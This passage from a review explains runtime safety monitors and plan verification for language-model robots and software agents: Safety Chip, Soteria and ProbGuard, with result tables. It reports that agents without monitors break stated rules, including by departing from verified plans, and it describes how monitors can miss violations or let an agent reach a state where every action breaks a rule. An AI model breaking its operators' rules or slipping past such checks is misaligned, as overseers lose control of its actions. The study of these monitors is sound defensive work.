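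Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), built such a monitor for robots whose language model chooses one action at a time. An expert states the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and the expert corrects the formulas. Software then combines the formulas into one automaton. Before each action, the monitor works out how the action would change the propositions and updates the automaton's state to match. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it, and a language model explains the problem to the planner, which tries again.

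The monitor also handles rules that require a later action, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." While the robot is working, the fridge may be open because the robot can still close it. When the planner signals that the task is finished, the automaton must be in an accepting state, so the robot can't stop with the fridge open.

The tests covered 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. All the language processing used GPT-4, a model from 2023. One set of rules concerned only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects.

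| Method | Room rules: success | Room rules: safety | Object rules: success | Object rules: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100 percent safety rate follows almost directly from the design. The simulator supplied the true state of every object and experts had approved the formulas, so the monitor could fail only through a programming error. The row with unchecked formulas is more informative about ordinary use. Translation errors let some violations through and blocked harmless actions, which lowered the success rate below that of a robot with no rules.

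The researchers tested the Safety Chip on a real robot dog with an arm, using two tasks with up to ten rules each. It had a 100 percent safety rate and a 98 percent success rate. When the rules were only in the prompt, the safety rate was 34 percent overall and zero with more than five rules. In three further tests where the rules made the task impossible, the Safety Chip stopped the robot, while the other systems attempted the task and broke the rules. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures in these tests.

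Newer models follow written rules better, but they still break some. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) broke at least one rule in 18 percent of the airline tasks that He and colleagues gave it.

### A verified plan and a monitor together

A monitor can allow a robot to reach a position from which every action breaks a rule. Suppose the robot must never put an old cup on a wet surface and never hold one for more than a minute. If every surface is wet, the monitor allows the robot to pick up an old cup, but a minute later the robot must break one of the rules. The Safety Chip checks that its automaton can still reach an accepting state, but the automaton represents only the rules, not which surfaces are wet. Checking the whole plan in advance, with a model that includes the wet surfaces, would reveal the problem.

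Soteria, a system from He and colleagues, combines both checks for software agents. A language model writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Before the agent acts, Dafny tries to prove that the plan uses each tool correctly, can't get stuck and obeys every policy rule on every path. If the proof fails, the planner can retry up to eight times. While the agent acts, a monitor tests each tool call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent uses the plan to find another way forward.

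The researchers added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks. The success columns count only tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
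| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone prevented few violations, probably because the agent was free to depart from its plan. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans by GPT-5.4-mini passed verification, so the other three can hardly explain most of the remaining violations. A robot needs the monitor if its language model chooses each action, since it can depart from its plan more freely than a robot that runs a verified program.

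Across 207 tasks and four language models, Soteria's agents broke none of the encoded rules, but their success rates varied much more. With Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded on 88 percent of airline tasks and 90 percent of retail tasks, but only 19 percent of file and document tasks. The best competing method succeeded on 56, 46 and 12 percent, respectively.

The proofs rely on each tool behaving as described. If a result contradicts the description, Soteria stops. That is reasonable for a booking system, where tools usually work as described and a blocked call changes nothing. But a robot's grip often fails, and stopping while pouring hot water may cause the accident the rule was meant to prevent. So a robot's monitor needs a safe way to stop from every state, and an engineer has to check that too.

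### The size of the tasks so far

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Tidying a kitchen with 30 objects out of place takes at least 90 actions if the robot must pick up, carry and put down each one. The plan's length is less of an obstacle than the roughly one billion combinations of objects in and out of place. Checking a short plan for each object avoids most of the growth in combinations, if the plans can be joined safely. Soteria uses sub-plans in a similar way, which reduced the typical plan from 11 states to 8.

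Tools for fixed workflows can handle graphs with 5,000 nodes in under a second, but someone must supply the whole graph in advance. Monitors work with plans that change along the way, and AgentSpec takes milliseconds per rule.

ProbGuard, another system in the review, is designed to predict violations beyond the next few actions. It learns a Markov chain from earlier runs and intervenes when a violation becomes too probable. In household tests, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent of its tasks. Its probabilities come from those earlier runs, so they are no more reliable in an unfamiliar kitchen than other calibrated estimates.

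The evidence for most of these systems is thin. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims in the field and gave seven of them the lowest rating, usually because a claim rested on one or two studies in a narrow setting. They suggest future research on monitors calibrated with conformal prediction, which would attach a tested error rate to each warning.
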